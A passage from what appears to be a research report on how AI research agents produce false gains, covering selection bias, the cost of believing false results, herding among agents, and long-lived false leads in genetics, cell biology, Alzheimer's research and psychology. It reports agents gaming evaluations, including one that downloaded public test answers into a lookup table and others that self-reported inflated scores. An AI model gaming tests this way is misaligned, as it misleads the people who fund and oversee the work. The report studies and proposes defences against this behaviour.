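| | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The rows with a good start are closest to the situation where a team asks an agent to improve a method the team has already tuned. These rows had little room for improvement, but a search with 16 items still produced apparent gains of 12 to 25 points.

For GEPA, a larger validation set made the reported gain more accurate but did not lead to better prompts. Scoring each candidate on 256 items used up the budget, so the search examined far fewer candidates. A team might therefore reasonably let an agent search with a small set, as long as the team doesn't use the resulting score to decide what to fund. These results concern only the optimisers' internal scores. The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets.

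### Stricter acceptance rules and a separate audit

An obvious response is to make it harder for a change to be accepted. Hu and Tang tried three such rules in complete runs. The first accepted a change only if it passed a significance test at the 5 percent level. The second picked the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third judged the measured gain in light of how often rewrites had helped in pilot runs.

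None of the three rules improved on keeping whatever scored better. With 16 items, the significance test rejected almost everything, and so lost 7.4 points of held-out gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. The other two rules ended about 2 points behind on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

The rules did better on single decisions with fresh items. Keeping the top scorer on a 16-item test lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and the rule based on pilot runs did 0.77 points better than that. This analysis was exploratory, but a one-off decision about method A is more like these single decisions than like 20 rounds on the same test items.

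A separate audit worked better than any of the rules. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 items uses to score candidates. The audit removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the root-mean-square error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

An error of 5.7 points is still large when the average true gain in those runs was 6.2. Doubling the audit to 128 items only reduced the error to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. Even that would be far too few to measure the lead of the winner of the 16 versions. To measure a real lead of 0.56 points with a standard error half that size, the team would need about 115 times as many items as gave the error of 3 points. If it cannot collect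 that many, it should plan on the corrected estimate and treat the winner as a roughly average version of method A.

The audit items also lose their value if the team uses them to choose a version. If the team scores five versions on them and keeps the best, that version's score on the audit items is biased upward too.

Hu and Tang tested only prompt editing, on tasks with fixed scoring rules and with models of at most 27 billion parameters. They did not test agents that write code or train models. Training a model adds noise from the random seed, which would make the winner's curse worse if the true effects were as spread out as they are in prompt editing.

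### When a scoring bug wins the search

The formula assumes that every candidate's error comes from the same distribution. A bug in the scoring code can produce a far larger error than chance would, and a search for the highest score will select the affected candidate. If each candidate has a 1 percent chance of containing a bug that produces a perfect score, the chance that at least one does is 15 percent in a search over 16 candidates and 95 percent in a search over 300.

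*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from work on a research agent at Meta. A bug in the evaluation code gave perfect validation scores regardless of the data, which destroyed all later progress in the search. No solution can beat a perfect score, so every later improvement looks like a failure.

The search method makes this worse. AIRA2 keeps a population of solutions and creates new ones by modifying or combining earlier ones, strongly favoring the highest-ranked. With its settings, it would choose the top solution in a population of 16 as a parent 31 percent of the time. If that solution has a bug, many of its descendants will inherit the bug and also rank near the top.

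To correct this, Hambardzumyan and colleagues took the scoring away from the agent. They split the labelled data once, before the search, and used the same split for every solution. The agent could see and train on 80 percent of the data. To guide the search, a separate program scored each solution on another 10 percent and showed the agent only the score. They kept the last 10 percent out of the search and used it only to pick the final solution.

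They compared this arrangement with one in which agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, on 30 data-science competitions. They measured success by where a solution would have ranked among the human entrants. The hidden evaluation added 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, according to their text, though their results table implies differences of 15.0 and 19.7. Without it, performance stagnated between 24 and 72 hours.

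Selecting on the search data and selecting on the data kept for the final choice gave almost equally good solutions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the agents in earlier work had suffered from inconsistent, noisy scoring and had not memorised the validation data. This does not contradict Hu and Tang's results, since a tenth of a competition's data is usually far more than 16 items. But the comparison changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from hiding the labels and how much from using the same split every time.

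A hidden evaluation does not help if the answers are public. On a different benchmark of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. A manual audit of the code found problems with 5 of those 11 results. In one, the agent had downloaded the test answers from the dataset's public repository and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score.

### Measuring the gain when nothing has changed

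A team can measure how much of a gain its procedure creates by running it on something that has not changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* with the language model Qwen3-8B and problems from AIME, an American school maths competition. Some studies count a problem as learned if the model never solved it in a fixed number of attempts before training but solved it at least once afterwards. Xu and colleagues evaluated the same untrained model twice, with 128 attempts per problem each time. By this rule, the model had learned 7 of the 25 problems that it never solved in the first evaluation.

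The cause is again selection. A problem that the model solves in 1 percent of attempts has a 28 percent chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, and a 72 percent chance of being solved at least once in the next 128. The rule selects problems on which the model was unlucky the first time, so later successes count as learning even when only the model's luck has changed.

Requiring two successes brought the false rate down to zero on that pair of evaluations, because all seven successes were single lucky attempts. But across all 110 ordered pairs of Xu and colleagues' 11 evaluations of the untrained model, the false rate was still 5.8 percent. Four evaluations were too few to estimate this rate reliably, while nine were about enough. A single rerun of the baseline is therefore weak evidence about how much the baseline varies.

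Xu and colleagues found real gains with a better test. They pooled all the evaluations of the untrained model and tested each problem separately against that pool. Under this test, the untrained model showed no improvements, a model trained on its own majority answers improved on 19 of 60 problems, and one trained on a stronger model's answers improved on 36. The evidence comes from only one model family and three rounds of training.

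The methods being compared also need the same number of tries. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model. They tested three models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the search could use the tasks' own tests, a single attempt with the evolved harness solved 69.7 percent of tasks, up from 67.6 percent with the original. Making five attempts with the original harness and keeping one that passed solved 82.0 percent. On 34 tasks not used in the search, the original and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2 percent.

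In the same study, rewriting the harness produced large gains on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games without instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could rewrite its harness and 43.3 when it could only revise its attempts. Both approaches had the same budget and kept their best score, so picking the best raised both scores. The aim was to do well on each game, not to find a harness that works elsewhere.

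A matched test of method A would compare the best of its 16 versions with the best of 16 baseline runs. If the average version is no better than the baseline, the best baseline run will score about 5.3 points above the baseline's true score by luck. The reported advantage then shrinks from 5.6 points to about 0.3, slightly less than the real advantage of 0.56 points.

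## Adding up the cost of believing a false result

Suppose method A does not work and the team believes the report anyway. The $500 test is the smallest part of the loss. The team also pays for follow-up work on A, drops or postpones work on methods B to E, and eventually has to remove A from any later work that relies on it.

Most studies of agents' false reports only count them. Yang and colleagues measured how long errors took to correct, but only for errors that a user had already challenged. The cost model below is therefore original to this report, and its inputs are invented. It is meant to show which inputs matter, and a team using it would need to substitute its own numbers.

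### Follow-up spending

The model has three parameters. The team spends c in the first week of follow-up work, and its weekly spending grows by a factor of g for as long as it believes the result. Each week, somebody recognises the error with probability d, if nobody has already.

Assume that the team spends each week's money first and finds the error, if at all, at the end of the week. The first week then costs c for certain. The second week would cost c × g, but the team spends that only if the error survived the first week, which has probability 1 − d, so the expected spending is c × g(1 − d). The third week adds another factor of g(1 − d), and so on. Over ten weeks:

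expected follow-up spending = the sum of c × (g(1 − d))^t, for t = 0 to 9

For method A, c is $2,000 and g is 1.2. Weekly spending rises from $2,000 to $2,400 to $2,880, and reaches about $10,300 in the tenth week if nobody notices the error. The expected total depends heavily on d.

| Weekly chance of finding the error (d) | g(1 − d) | Expected spending over 10 weeks | Expected spending over 20 weeks |
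|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.72 | $6,900 | $7,100 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | $16,800 | $27,900 |
| 0.05 | 1.14 | $38,700 | $182,000 |

Over ten weeks, the follow-up work costs about 14, 34 or 77 times as much as the $500 test.

The last column shows why it matters whether g(1 − d) is above or below 1. When it is below 1, each week adds less to the expected total than the last, because the chance that the team is still spending falls faster than the spending grows. At d = 0.4, the total is nearly complete after ten weeks and would reach only about $7,100 even without a deadline. When g(1 − d) is above 1, each week adds more than the last, and only the deadline or the budget limits the total. If spending grows by 20 percent a week, g(1 − d) equals 1 at d = 1/6, and every week adds $2,000.

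In a ten-week project, expected spending rises gradually near the threshold, from $16,800 just below it, at d = 0.2, to $20,000 exactly on it. The threshold matters for long projects and for teams that increase their spending quickly. If spending grew by 50 percent a week, the team would need at least a one in three chance of finding the error each week to stay below the threshold.

The cost also varies widely around the average. At d = 0.2, the team has a one in five chance of stopping after the first week, having spent $2,000. In the median case, it stops after four weeks, having spent about $10,700. It also has a 13 percent chance of continuing for all ten weeks and spending $51,900, and those cases make up 42 percent of the expected spending. A team that judges by its typical false lead will therefore underestimate the average cost.

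The weakest assumption is that d stays the same. People look much more closely at a new method than at one that has become part of the baseline. If d were 0.2 for the first three weeks and 0.05 after that, expected spending would rise from $16,800 to about $24,800. But d could also rise over time, since a larger run repeats the test with more data and may expose the error.

In medicine and psychology, some false leads have lasted for years. If the average delay is two years, d is about 1 percent a week, and nine times out of ten the team would still believe in method A at the end of its ten weeks.

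### What the other methods would have earned

While the team works on A, methods B to E wait, and it is easy to count part of this loss twice. Suppose a week of work on B, the best of the waiting methods, would cost $2,000 and return $3,500 on average, after allowing for the chance that B fails. A team that spends the week and the $2,000 on A instead loses $3,500 of value. Adding the $2,000 as wasted spending gives $5,500, which is too high because the team would have spent that $2,000 on B anyway.

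The model avoids this by counting only the lost surplus, which is what the alternative would have returned beyond its cost. That surplus is $1,500 for each week the team still believes in A. The expected number of such weeks is the sum of (1 − d)^t over the ten weeks, or about 4.5 at d = 0.2. The surplus lost by leaving the other methods waiting is therefore about $6,700, which brings the total to nearly $23,500.

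| Weekly chance of finding the error (d) | Follow-up spending | Expected weeks of delay | Lost surplus | Total | Multiple of the $500 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $6,900 | 2.5 | $3,700 | $10,600 | 21 |
| 0.2 | $16,800 | 4.5 | $6,700 | $23,500 | 47 |
| 0.05 | $38,700 | 8.0 | $12,000 | $50,700 | 101 |

These totals are what the team loses if the report is false, which on the earlier estimate has a 72 percent chance.

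Charging $1,500 for each lost week assumes the time can't be made up. That assumption fits a team with ten weeks and a fixed deadline. A lab with no deadline could start on B four or five weeks late and still get most of its value, so its only losses would come from the delay itself, such as a missed product release or a competitor publishing first.

The charge could also be too low. Weekly spending on A more than quintuples over the ten weeks. If the extra money and people come from other productive work, the lost surplus grows along with the follow-up spending.

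### Cleaning up

The $23,500 doesn't include the cost of undoing what the team built on the error. That cost depends on how far method A has spread by the time somebody finds the error, and agents that share their work can spread the method quickly.

*Athanor* (2026) describes four research agents that worked together on post-training, the training a language model gets after its initial training. They began sharing results after a notice at about hour 16, and then fetched 57 checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from one another. From hour 96 on, every new checkpoint they evaluated contained training by all four agents. If one agent's contribution had rested on a false result, the team would have had to go back to the previous day or earlier to find a checkpoint without it.

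Sometimes the cheapest way to deal with results that may be faulty is to discard them, but the runs that produced them still had to be paid for. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyses 10,000 machine learning experiments run by agents. To study how the agents' search converged, it uses only the experiments that ran after a bug fix, so that infrastructure faults would not distort the findings.

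Clean-up happens only when somebody finds the error, so a rough estimate of its cost adds a share of the follow-up spending in those cases alone. If that share is a quarter and d = 0.2, this adds about $2,800. The share would be much larger if other teams had already put method A into their own systems.

### When the cost stays small

A false report costs almost nothing if nobody acts on it. If the team files away the report on method A and continues with B, it has lost $500. The loss is also small when a claim of success leads to no extra work, as on the chip-design tasks that Shi and colleagues studied.

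Quick detection also keeps the cost down. If somebody always found the error by the end of the first week, believing the report would cost $3,500, including the lost surplus. Finding it on the first day would reduce the cost to about $700. Holding spending steady until the result has survived a few weeks also helps. With g at 1 and d at 0.4, expected follow-up spending over the ten weeks is $5,000.

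The multiple can mislead because it depends on the price of the test as much as on the damage. If an agent tested method A for $50, the multiple would rise from 47 to about 470, but the team would still lose $23,500. If the test cost $20,000, the multiple would be little more than 1. Research agents typically produce large multiples partly because they make the first experiment cheap.

### Why a dropped direction stays dropped

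In the model, the team returns to methods B through E as soon as it finds the error in A. In practice it may not, because follow-up work on one method produces evidence only about that method.

Suppose method B really adds 2 points, but the team tested it only once, with a measurement error of 3 points, and the test showed a loss of 1 point. A result that bad or worse would occur about 16 percent of the time. The agent then reports a gain of 5 points for method A, which really adds nothing, and the team backs A. Every experiment on A is also a new measurement of A, so its estimate falls from 5 towards 0. The estimate for B stays at −1 because nobody tests it again. Even when the estimate for A reaches 0, it is still higher than the estimate for B, so a team that always picks the method with the highest estimate will not go back to B.

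The team therefore tends to discover an error in a method's favour eventually, at the costs in the tables above, but an error against a method can last indefinitely. If the team never returned to the waiting methods, it would lose surplus in all ten weeks. That loss would be $15,000 instead of $6,700, and the total at d = 0.2 would rise to about $31,800.

Statisticians who study repeated choices between uncertain options have a standard remedy, an algorithm called upper confidence bound (UCB). It adds a bonus to each option's estimated value, and the bonus is larger for options with fewer trials. An option that did badly once will eventually get another trial, because its bonus grows while other options are tried.

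Language models do not seem to retry rejected options by themselves. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents handed tasks to one of two peers, one better than the other, in 30 runs of 50 rounds each. The bandit algorithm UCB settled mostly on the better peer and occasionally tried the other. The language-model agents committed to one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse peer. Choosing a colleague is simpler than choosing a research direction, but in both cases an agent gets no new evidence about an option it has stopped choosing.

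Research agents behave similarly. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is a case study of one agent that worked on the design of neural networks. The agent never proposed several of the directions listed in its instructions, including training on progressively harder material, learning from a larger model, and repeating experiments with several random seeds. It kept working on whatever had recently succeeded, which the paper calls "success-chasing". Repeating an experiment with several seeds is one of the easiest ways to find out whether a recent success was luck, so an agent that skips it is less likely to find the error.

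The paper argues that the workflow around the agent matters at least as much as the model, and that the agent would probably have behaved differently in a workflow that ran several designs in parallel and required some long shots. A single case cannot separate the effect of the workflow from that of the model.

Telling an agent to explore for longer may not be enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that agents in pilot runs settled on an approach too early. The researchers then barred the agents from starting to write a paper in the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

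Extra computing time does not reliably help either. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) followed eight independent agents on the same research task. They settled into five groups of similar ideas, which the paper calls "idea basins", and stayed there. Independent runs levelled off at substantially different scores, and the gaps remained after much more computation. An agent that starts in a poor basin because of a false early success could therefore use up its whole budget there. Part of the paper's remedy is to have the agent try several continuations and choose among them by score, which broadened the search. If those scores are noisy, though, the choice is subject to the winner's curse.

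### Do agents crowd around an early success?

So far the follow-up spending has come from one team. If many agents share their results, a reported success can also attract agents that were working on something else. In the model, this raises g. It also raises the lost surplus, because work stops on more of the other directions.

In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, tested how much agents follow one another when they choose what to read. He adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs after seeing how often others had downloaded them. He gave 1,000 agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the titles and abstracts of the 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent listed the papers it would read in full, with no limit on the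 number.

The agents worked one after another in ten separate communities of 100. Agents in five of the communities saw how many earlier agents had chosen each paper, while those in the other five saw nothing about other agents' choices.

| Outcome | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers that at least one agent chose, over five communities | 90 | 73 |
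| Papers that received 80 percent of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |

The overall ranking of the papers was nearly the same in both conditions, so the counts mostly concentrated choices on papers that the agents already liked. But early differences between communities lasted longer when agents could see the counts. With counts visible, a paper that led by 10 percentage points among a community's first ten agents, after allowing for its general popularity, still led by 3.1 points among the other 90. Without counts, the lead shrank to 0.2 points.

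This part of the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a head start from a paper's own appeal, so Chupilkin ran a second one with 200 new agents in 20 communities of ten. He used 20 papers of middling popularity. In each community, he displayed five earlier choices for each of ten papers chosen at random and none for the other ten. A partner community got the opposite arrangement, so he could compare each paper with and without the head start.

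The agents chose a paper 14.45 percent of the time when it started from zero and 60.00 percent of the time when it started from five. The difference of 45.55 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 41.20 to 49.90. It was 43.4 points among the first five agents and 47.7 among the last five, so it did not fade as the ten agents took their turns.

This is close to what a false positive does, because the papers got their lead by chance and later agents treated it as a reason to choose them. The size of the effect needs careful interpretation, though. Half of the 20 papers had a head start, so the gap counts both the choices they gained and the choices the other half lost. The communities were also very small, and one model made all the decisions.

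Agents may be more prone to herding than people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) let agents see one another's recommendations and measured how far their choices moved from what agents recommended independently. The shift was about nine times as large as in the original Music Lab data with a weak display of popularity, and about four times as large with a strong one. The paper treats this comparison as qualitative because the people chose songs and the agents had a different task. The choices of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, moved less than half as far as those of other models.

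### Crowding when agents do the research

Reading lists are only a proxy for research spending. Chupilkin's agents did not have to read the papers they chose, and they could choose more without giving anything up. A team with a limited budget might examine a popular method more closely before paying for it, or might have to drop something else to fund it. Evidence from agents that ran experiments is therefore more useful, although there is less of it.

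The largest such study is *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a company that runs a website for discussing scientific papers. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), the project grew from one laboratory to five and finally to 35, running 936 agents. Over twelve weeks, the agents posted 936 studies with code and data to a shared server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up themselves. Most of the experiments trained or examined open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

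People supplied the hardware, the budgets and the general topics. The agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote the papers, and the rules barred people from programming, debugging or drafting. Infobae's *Eduardo Levy Yeyati* (2026) reports that agents on Claude models produced 66.5 percent of the studies and agents on GPT models 6.7 percent, while a quarter came from models that the laboratories did not declare. The laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and nobody fully verified their reports, according to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed.

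In the project's controlled trials of score sharing, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Maier gives no figures for these trials, so his account is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size. The trials are still closer to the team's problem than a reading list is, because research agents report scores for their own methods.

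Other findings from the same project suggest that crowding is not inevitable. Chains of citations among the agents' papers were no deeper than chance would produce, so the agents were not building long series of studies on a few early results. Once the laboratories gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of posting them. In the cost model, catching an error that quickly would limit the loss to a few hundred dollars. Many errors lasted longer, however, and reviewers found some only by running the code.

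A second case involves money for computing as well as attention. Transformer Lab built Research City, a system in which labs made up of agents compete for computing credit. *A Society of Researchers* (2026), by Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone of Transformer Lab, reports some ten thousand agent researchers in it. A human "mayor" writes calls for proposals, and a panel of AI judges chooses which proposals to fund. The first research direction was to improve the pretraining of language models, and the call named no technique.

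The labs read the literature, and their work converged on growth, which means building a model from a smaller trained one instead of training it from scratch. One of the first funded labs measured a small gain but could not say whether the small model's training should count against the budget. The mayor wrote the later calls in response to the labs' papers, so they narrowed as the work did. A lab that had not taken part in the early work then rebuilt the whole training pipeline and counted the small model's training as part of the grown model's computing. It reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30 percent less computing.

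Several labs that had never communicated with each other have tested whether growth still comes out ahead when costs are counted this way, and their results disagree. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question. The saving may well be real, but the city keeps paying for research on growth in the meantime. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with other ways of organising agents on the same budget, so we don't know whether agents organised differently would have converged as much.

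They did try to prevent early convergence by having the city's labs present results at periodic conferences, so that different approaches get some testing before everyone learns which one is ahead. The team with method A could do something similar by letting the agents on methods B to E finish their first tests before seeing A's score.

Agents can also converge without following a leader. In *Athanor*, all four agents picked the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main training data within the first hour, and none ran a controlled comparison with another source. They had access to 447 datasets, looked at 43 and used 27. The paper links this to Anthropic's observation that agents with the same model, software and context take very similar actions. When four agents agree for that reason, their agreement is hardly stronger evidence than one agent's choice.

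Whether crowding raises the cost of an error depends on what the newcomers do. Suppose crowding makes follow-up spending grow by 50 percent a week instead of 20 percent. At d = 0.2, expected follow-up spending over the ten weeks rises from $16,800 to $51,900. But if the newcomers also test method A and double d, the weekly chance of finding the error, to 0.4, expected spending falls to about $13,000, less than without the crowd. Newcomers that run on the same model and read the same write-up will probably increase spending more than they increase the chance of finding the error.

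### Alternatives that never reach the list

The cost model includes only alternatives the team has already thought of. If research agents also propose the ideas, good directions may be missing from that list.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, using five methods of prompting or organising agents and five language models. Each run started from five related papers, and all five methods asked for novel ideas. They converted every idea and every comparable human paper into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the average distance between pairs within each research area. A larger distance means a wider spread of ideas.

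The average distance for the agents' ideas was 0.554, which is 7.5 percent lower than the 0.599 for human papers. It was lower in all of the 12 scientific fields except mathematics. The agents' ideas were also closer to their starting papers (0.322) than later human papers citing those starting papers were (0.410). Only 10.5 percent of the ideas posed a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4 percent introduced a new method.

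Using several models helped only a little. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, still below the human figure. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest spread, at 0.518, and was the only one of the five that was not a small or medium-sized open-weight model.

The agents in this study proposed ideas without running any experiments, so we can't tell from it how they would react to a false success. There is also no obvious way to convert a 7.5 percent difference in this kind of distance into dollars. But the difference still affects how the team should think about methods B to E, because if the same agent proposed all five methods, the other four may resemble A closely enough to fail for the same reason. The surplus from switching to them would then be less than $1,500 a week, and the most valuable alternative might be one that nobody has proposed.

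## How long false leads lasted in biomedicine, genetics and psychology

In the cost model, the loss depends heavily on d, the weekly chance that somebody finds the error. Research agents are too new to have a record of errors that lasted for years, so this section uses four cases from human science, in genetics, cell biology, Alzheimer's research and psychology. They show how much work can follow a false result and how long that work can continue.

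### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genes account for about 37 percent of the differences in people's risk of depression. In the 1990s, scanning whole genomes cost too much, so researchers picked a gene that might matter and checked whether one version of it was more common in people with depression. The most popular choice was SLC6A4, which affects how the brain handles serotonin. Early studies of these candidate genes reported promising links, but attempts to repeat the studies gave inconsistent results.

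Research continued after the failures because researchers could keep the hypothesis in two ways. They could argue that the gene mattered only in certain circumstances. In 2003, Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events led to depression more often in people with the short version of SLC6A4, and by July 2018 their paper had more than 8,000 citations. Researchers could also test different variants of the same gene. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 a literature search on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 hits, and that researchers had tested almost 200 genes.

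In 2019, a team of geneticists tested the 18 genes most studied for links to depression between 1991 and 2016. They registered their main analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. Of the 16 variants they tested individually, only one passed their significance threshold, and its effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take over 100,000 people. None of the variants interacted with trauma or poverty. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

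Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. The geneticists simulated an extreme version of this problem by assigning half of the diagnoses and half of the reported traumas by coin toss. Even then, their samples were large enough to detect effects of the size that a typical small study could detect. They also found the expected effect of childhood trauma, which raised the odds of depression by a factor of about 1.7.

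Pollanen (2026) estimates in *The Certainty Bound* that this literature produced 4.9 false findings for every true one. He did not count actual findings but calculated the ratio from the formula for positive predictive value, assuming a prior of 2 percent, power of 50 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent.

A power of 50 percent seems far too high. The strongest variant in a later study of about 480,000 people raised the odds of depression by only 4.4 percent, and detecting an effect of that size with 80 percent power would take about 34,100 people. The median sample in 103 studies of gene–environment interactions from 2000 to 2009 was 345 people. A simple comparison of cases and controls with 345 people would have a power of about 6 percent, hardly more than the false positive rate. With Pollanen's prior, that power would give about 41 false findings for every true one.

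There were warning signs long before 2019. Critics had questioned the method since the 1990s. Of those 103 interaction studies, 96 percent of the ones testing a new interaction found a statistically significant effect, but only 27 percent of the replication attempts did. The replication attempts that found no significant effect also had larger samples than those that found one.

It is harder to say what the field should have done instead, because the alternatives changed over time. Before genome-wide scans became affordable, the neglected alternatives were larger samples and direct replication. The scans then offered a better method, but candidate gene studies continued. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, from 2021, found no link in a Pakistani sample and recommended studying the same six genes in more detail. A 2026 review, *Gene–Physical Activity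 Interplay in Depression*, still gathers candidate gene results, though it warns that physical activity is unlikely to interact strongly with any single common variant.

### Misidentified cell lines

A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, so many groups can experiment on the same kind of tissue. Sometimes another kind of cell gets into the culture and replaces the original. The most notorious contaminant is HeLa, grown from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer in 1951. According to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, Stanley Gartler published evidence in 1967 that HeLa had replaced 18 other lines, and Walter Nelson-Rees later raised the count to more than 40. Colleagues responded to both men with disbelief and resentment.

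Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, searched for papers that used any of 451 cell lines that are known to be misidentified and have no authentic stock. They found 32,755 papers, which had been cited more than 500,000 times. Of these papers, 57 percent dated from 2000 or later, three decades after the first warnings. In the samples they checked by hand, 6.5 percent of the papers had been wrongly included. But many papers don't name their cell lines in the title, abstract or keywords, so the search probably missed more papers than it wrongly included.

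They also traced three cases that they had drawn at random from the list, which makes these more representative than famous scandals.

| Cell line | Introduced | Exposed | Papers found | Papers after exposure | Latest paper found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVA-31 | 1993 | 2001 | 56 | 22 | 2016 |
| Four thymic lines | 1994 | 1999 | 69 | 43 | 2016 |
| JCA-1 | 1990 | 2001 | 64 | 18 | 2009 |

The false leads lasted eight years on average before they were exposed, which corresponds to a weekly chance of detection (d) of about 0.24 percent. At that rate, the team with method A would have a 2 percent chance of finding the error in ten weeks and could expect to spend about $51,200 of a possible $51,900 on follow-up work.

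The cost model assumes that spending stops when somebody finds the error, but 83 of the 189 papers (44 percent) came out after the correction. A few were probably already in preparation, though others appeared 15 years later, and most of their authors seem not to have known about the error. Of the 22 later papers on ALVA-31, 20 used the cells and only 2 mentioned the problem. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* describes the same pattern for eight lines contaminated with HeLa. Use of these lines kept growing after the official announcement.

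A mislabeled cell line does not always invalidate a result. Some experiments need only a human cell of any kind, and Horbach and Halffman point out that the data may still be valid once readers know what the cells really were. ALVA-31, labeled as a prostate cancer line, turned out to be PC-3, which is also a prostate cancer line. But one group had repeated its ALVA-31 experiments in PC-3 to show that its findings did not depend on one type of cell, and so had unknowingly compared a cell line with itself.

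Here, researchers had neglected to test the identity of their cell lines and use authentic ones, rather than to consider a rival theory. A standard genetic test has existed since 2001, yet *Cell line authentication* reports that about 65 percent of 747 manuscripts submitted to a journal lacked valid test documents. When the editors required these documents and checked a database of known problems, they found that 216 of 4,138 cell lines (5.2 percent) were misidentified.

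### The Alzheimer's protein Aβ∗56

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid beta builds up in the brain, and the amyloid hypothesis holds that this build-up causes the disease. In 2006, Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* that they had found a previously unknown cluster of amyloid beta molecules, Aβ∗56, in the brains of mice. Young rats injected with it became much worse at remembering what they had learned, such as the location of a hidden platform in a maze.

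By 2022, about 2,300 articles had cited the paper, and only four other basic research papers on Alzheimer's since 2006 had more citations, according to *Blots on a field?* (Piller, 2022). Over the same period, annual funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work on Alzheimer's and amyloid oligomers, the class of clusters that includes Aβ∗56, rose from almost nothing to $287 million. Researchers who favoured other causes, such as immune dysfunction or inflammation, complained that the field had sidelined them.

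Several laboratories looked for Aβ∗56 and failed to find it, but few published the failure. Journals often had little interest in negative results, and some researchers did not want to contradict a famous colleague. But the Harvard neurologist Dennis Selkoe reported in two 2008 papers that he could not find the cluster in human fluids or tissue.

The neuroscientist Matthew Schrag, who worked outside this line of research, exposed the problems publicly. In December 2021, he was investigating papers connected with a different Alzheimer's drug when he found complaints about Lesné's images on a website where scientists discuss possible errors. He then found similar signs of duplication in the *Nature* paper. The *Retraction Note* (2024) cites splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool. Ashe and five other authors agreed with the retraction, but Lesné disagreed. In July 2026, a *Retraction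 notice* (2026) withdrew a later paper because an image in it duplicated one from 2006.

People still disagree about how much the paper influenced the field. The Nobel laureate Thomas Südhof told Piller that it gave an important boost to the amyloid and oligomer hypotheses when doubts about them were growing. Selkoe and Cummings, in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, reply that researchers had found by 2008 that they could not replicate the result, and that the paper had "minimal, if any, impact" on the amyloid hypothesis. By their count, about 16 percent of the Alzheimer's drugs in development were based on that hypothesis, and none of those targeted Aβ∗56. Both men disclose ties to drug developers, but BioCentury's *Suspect papers on β-amyloid have little bearing on Alzheimer’s therapies* (2022) also found that the amyloid therapies in development did not depend on this cluster of papers.

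Their argument is convincing for drugs but weaker for basic research. Selkoe's 2008 papers studied human samples, while the original claim was about mice and rats, and most of the other failures were unpublished. A student who joined the field in 2010 would have found a celebrated paper and very little published evidence against it. Selkoe himself has cited the paper at least 13 times, and in May 2022 Lesné received a new NIH grant of up to five years.

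The $287 million isn't conclusive either, because it covers every project with those keywords, and many would probably have received money without the 2006 paper. Ashe rejects the suggestion that her work misled the field into targeting the amyloid deposits known as plaques. In a comment on Alzforum, a website for Alzheimer's researchers, she wrote that she had been warning for over 20 years that drugs against plaques would probably not work.

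### Ego depletion

In *Ego Depletion*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998) proposed that self-control draws on a limited store that runs down with use. In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat in front of fresh chocolate biscuits. Some were allowed to eat them, and others had to resist and eat radishes. The radish group then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for the chocolate group.

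*Ego Depletion and the Strength Model of Self-Control* (Hagger, Wood and colleagues, 2010) combined 198 tests of ego depletion and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. But if journals mostly publish successful tests, an average of published studies will overstate the effect.
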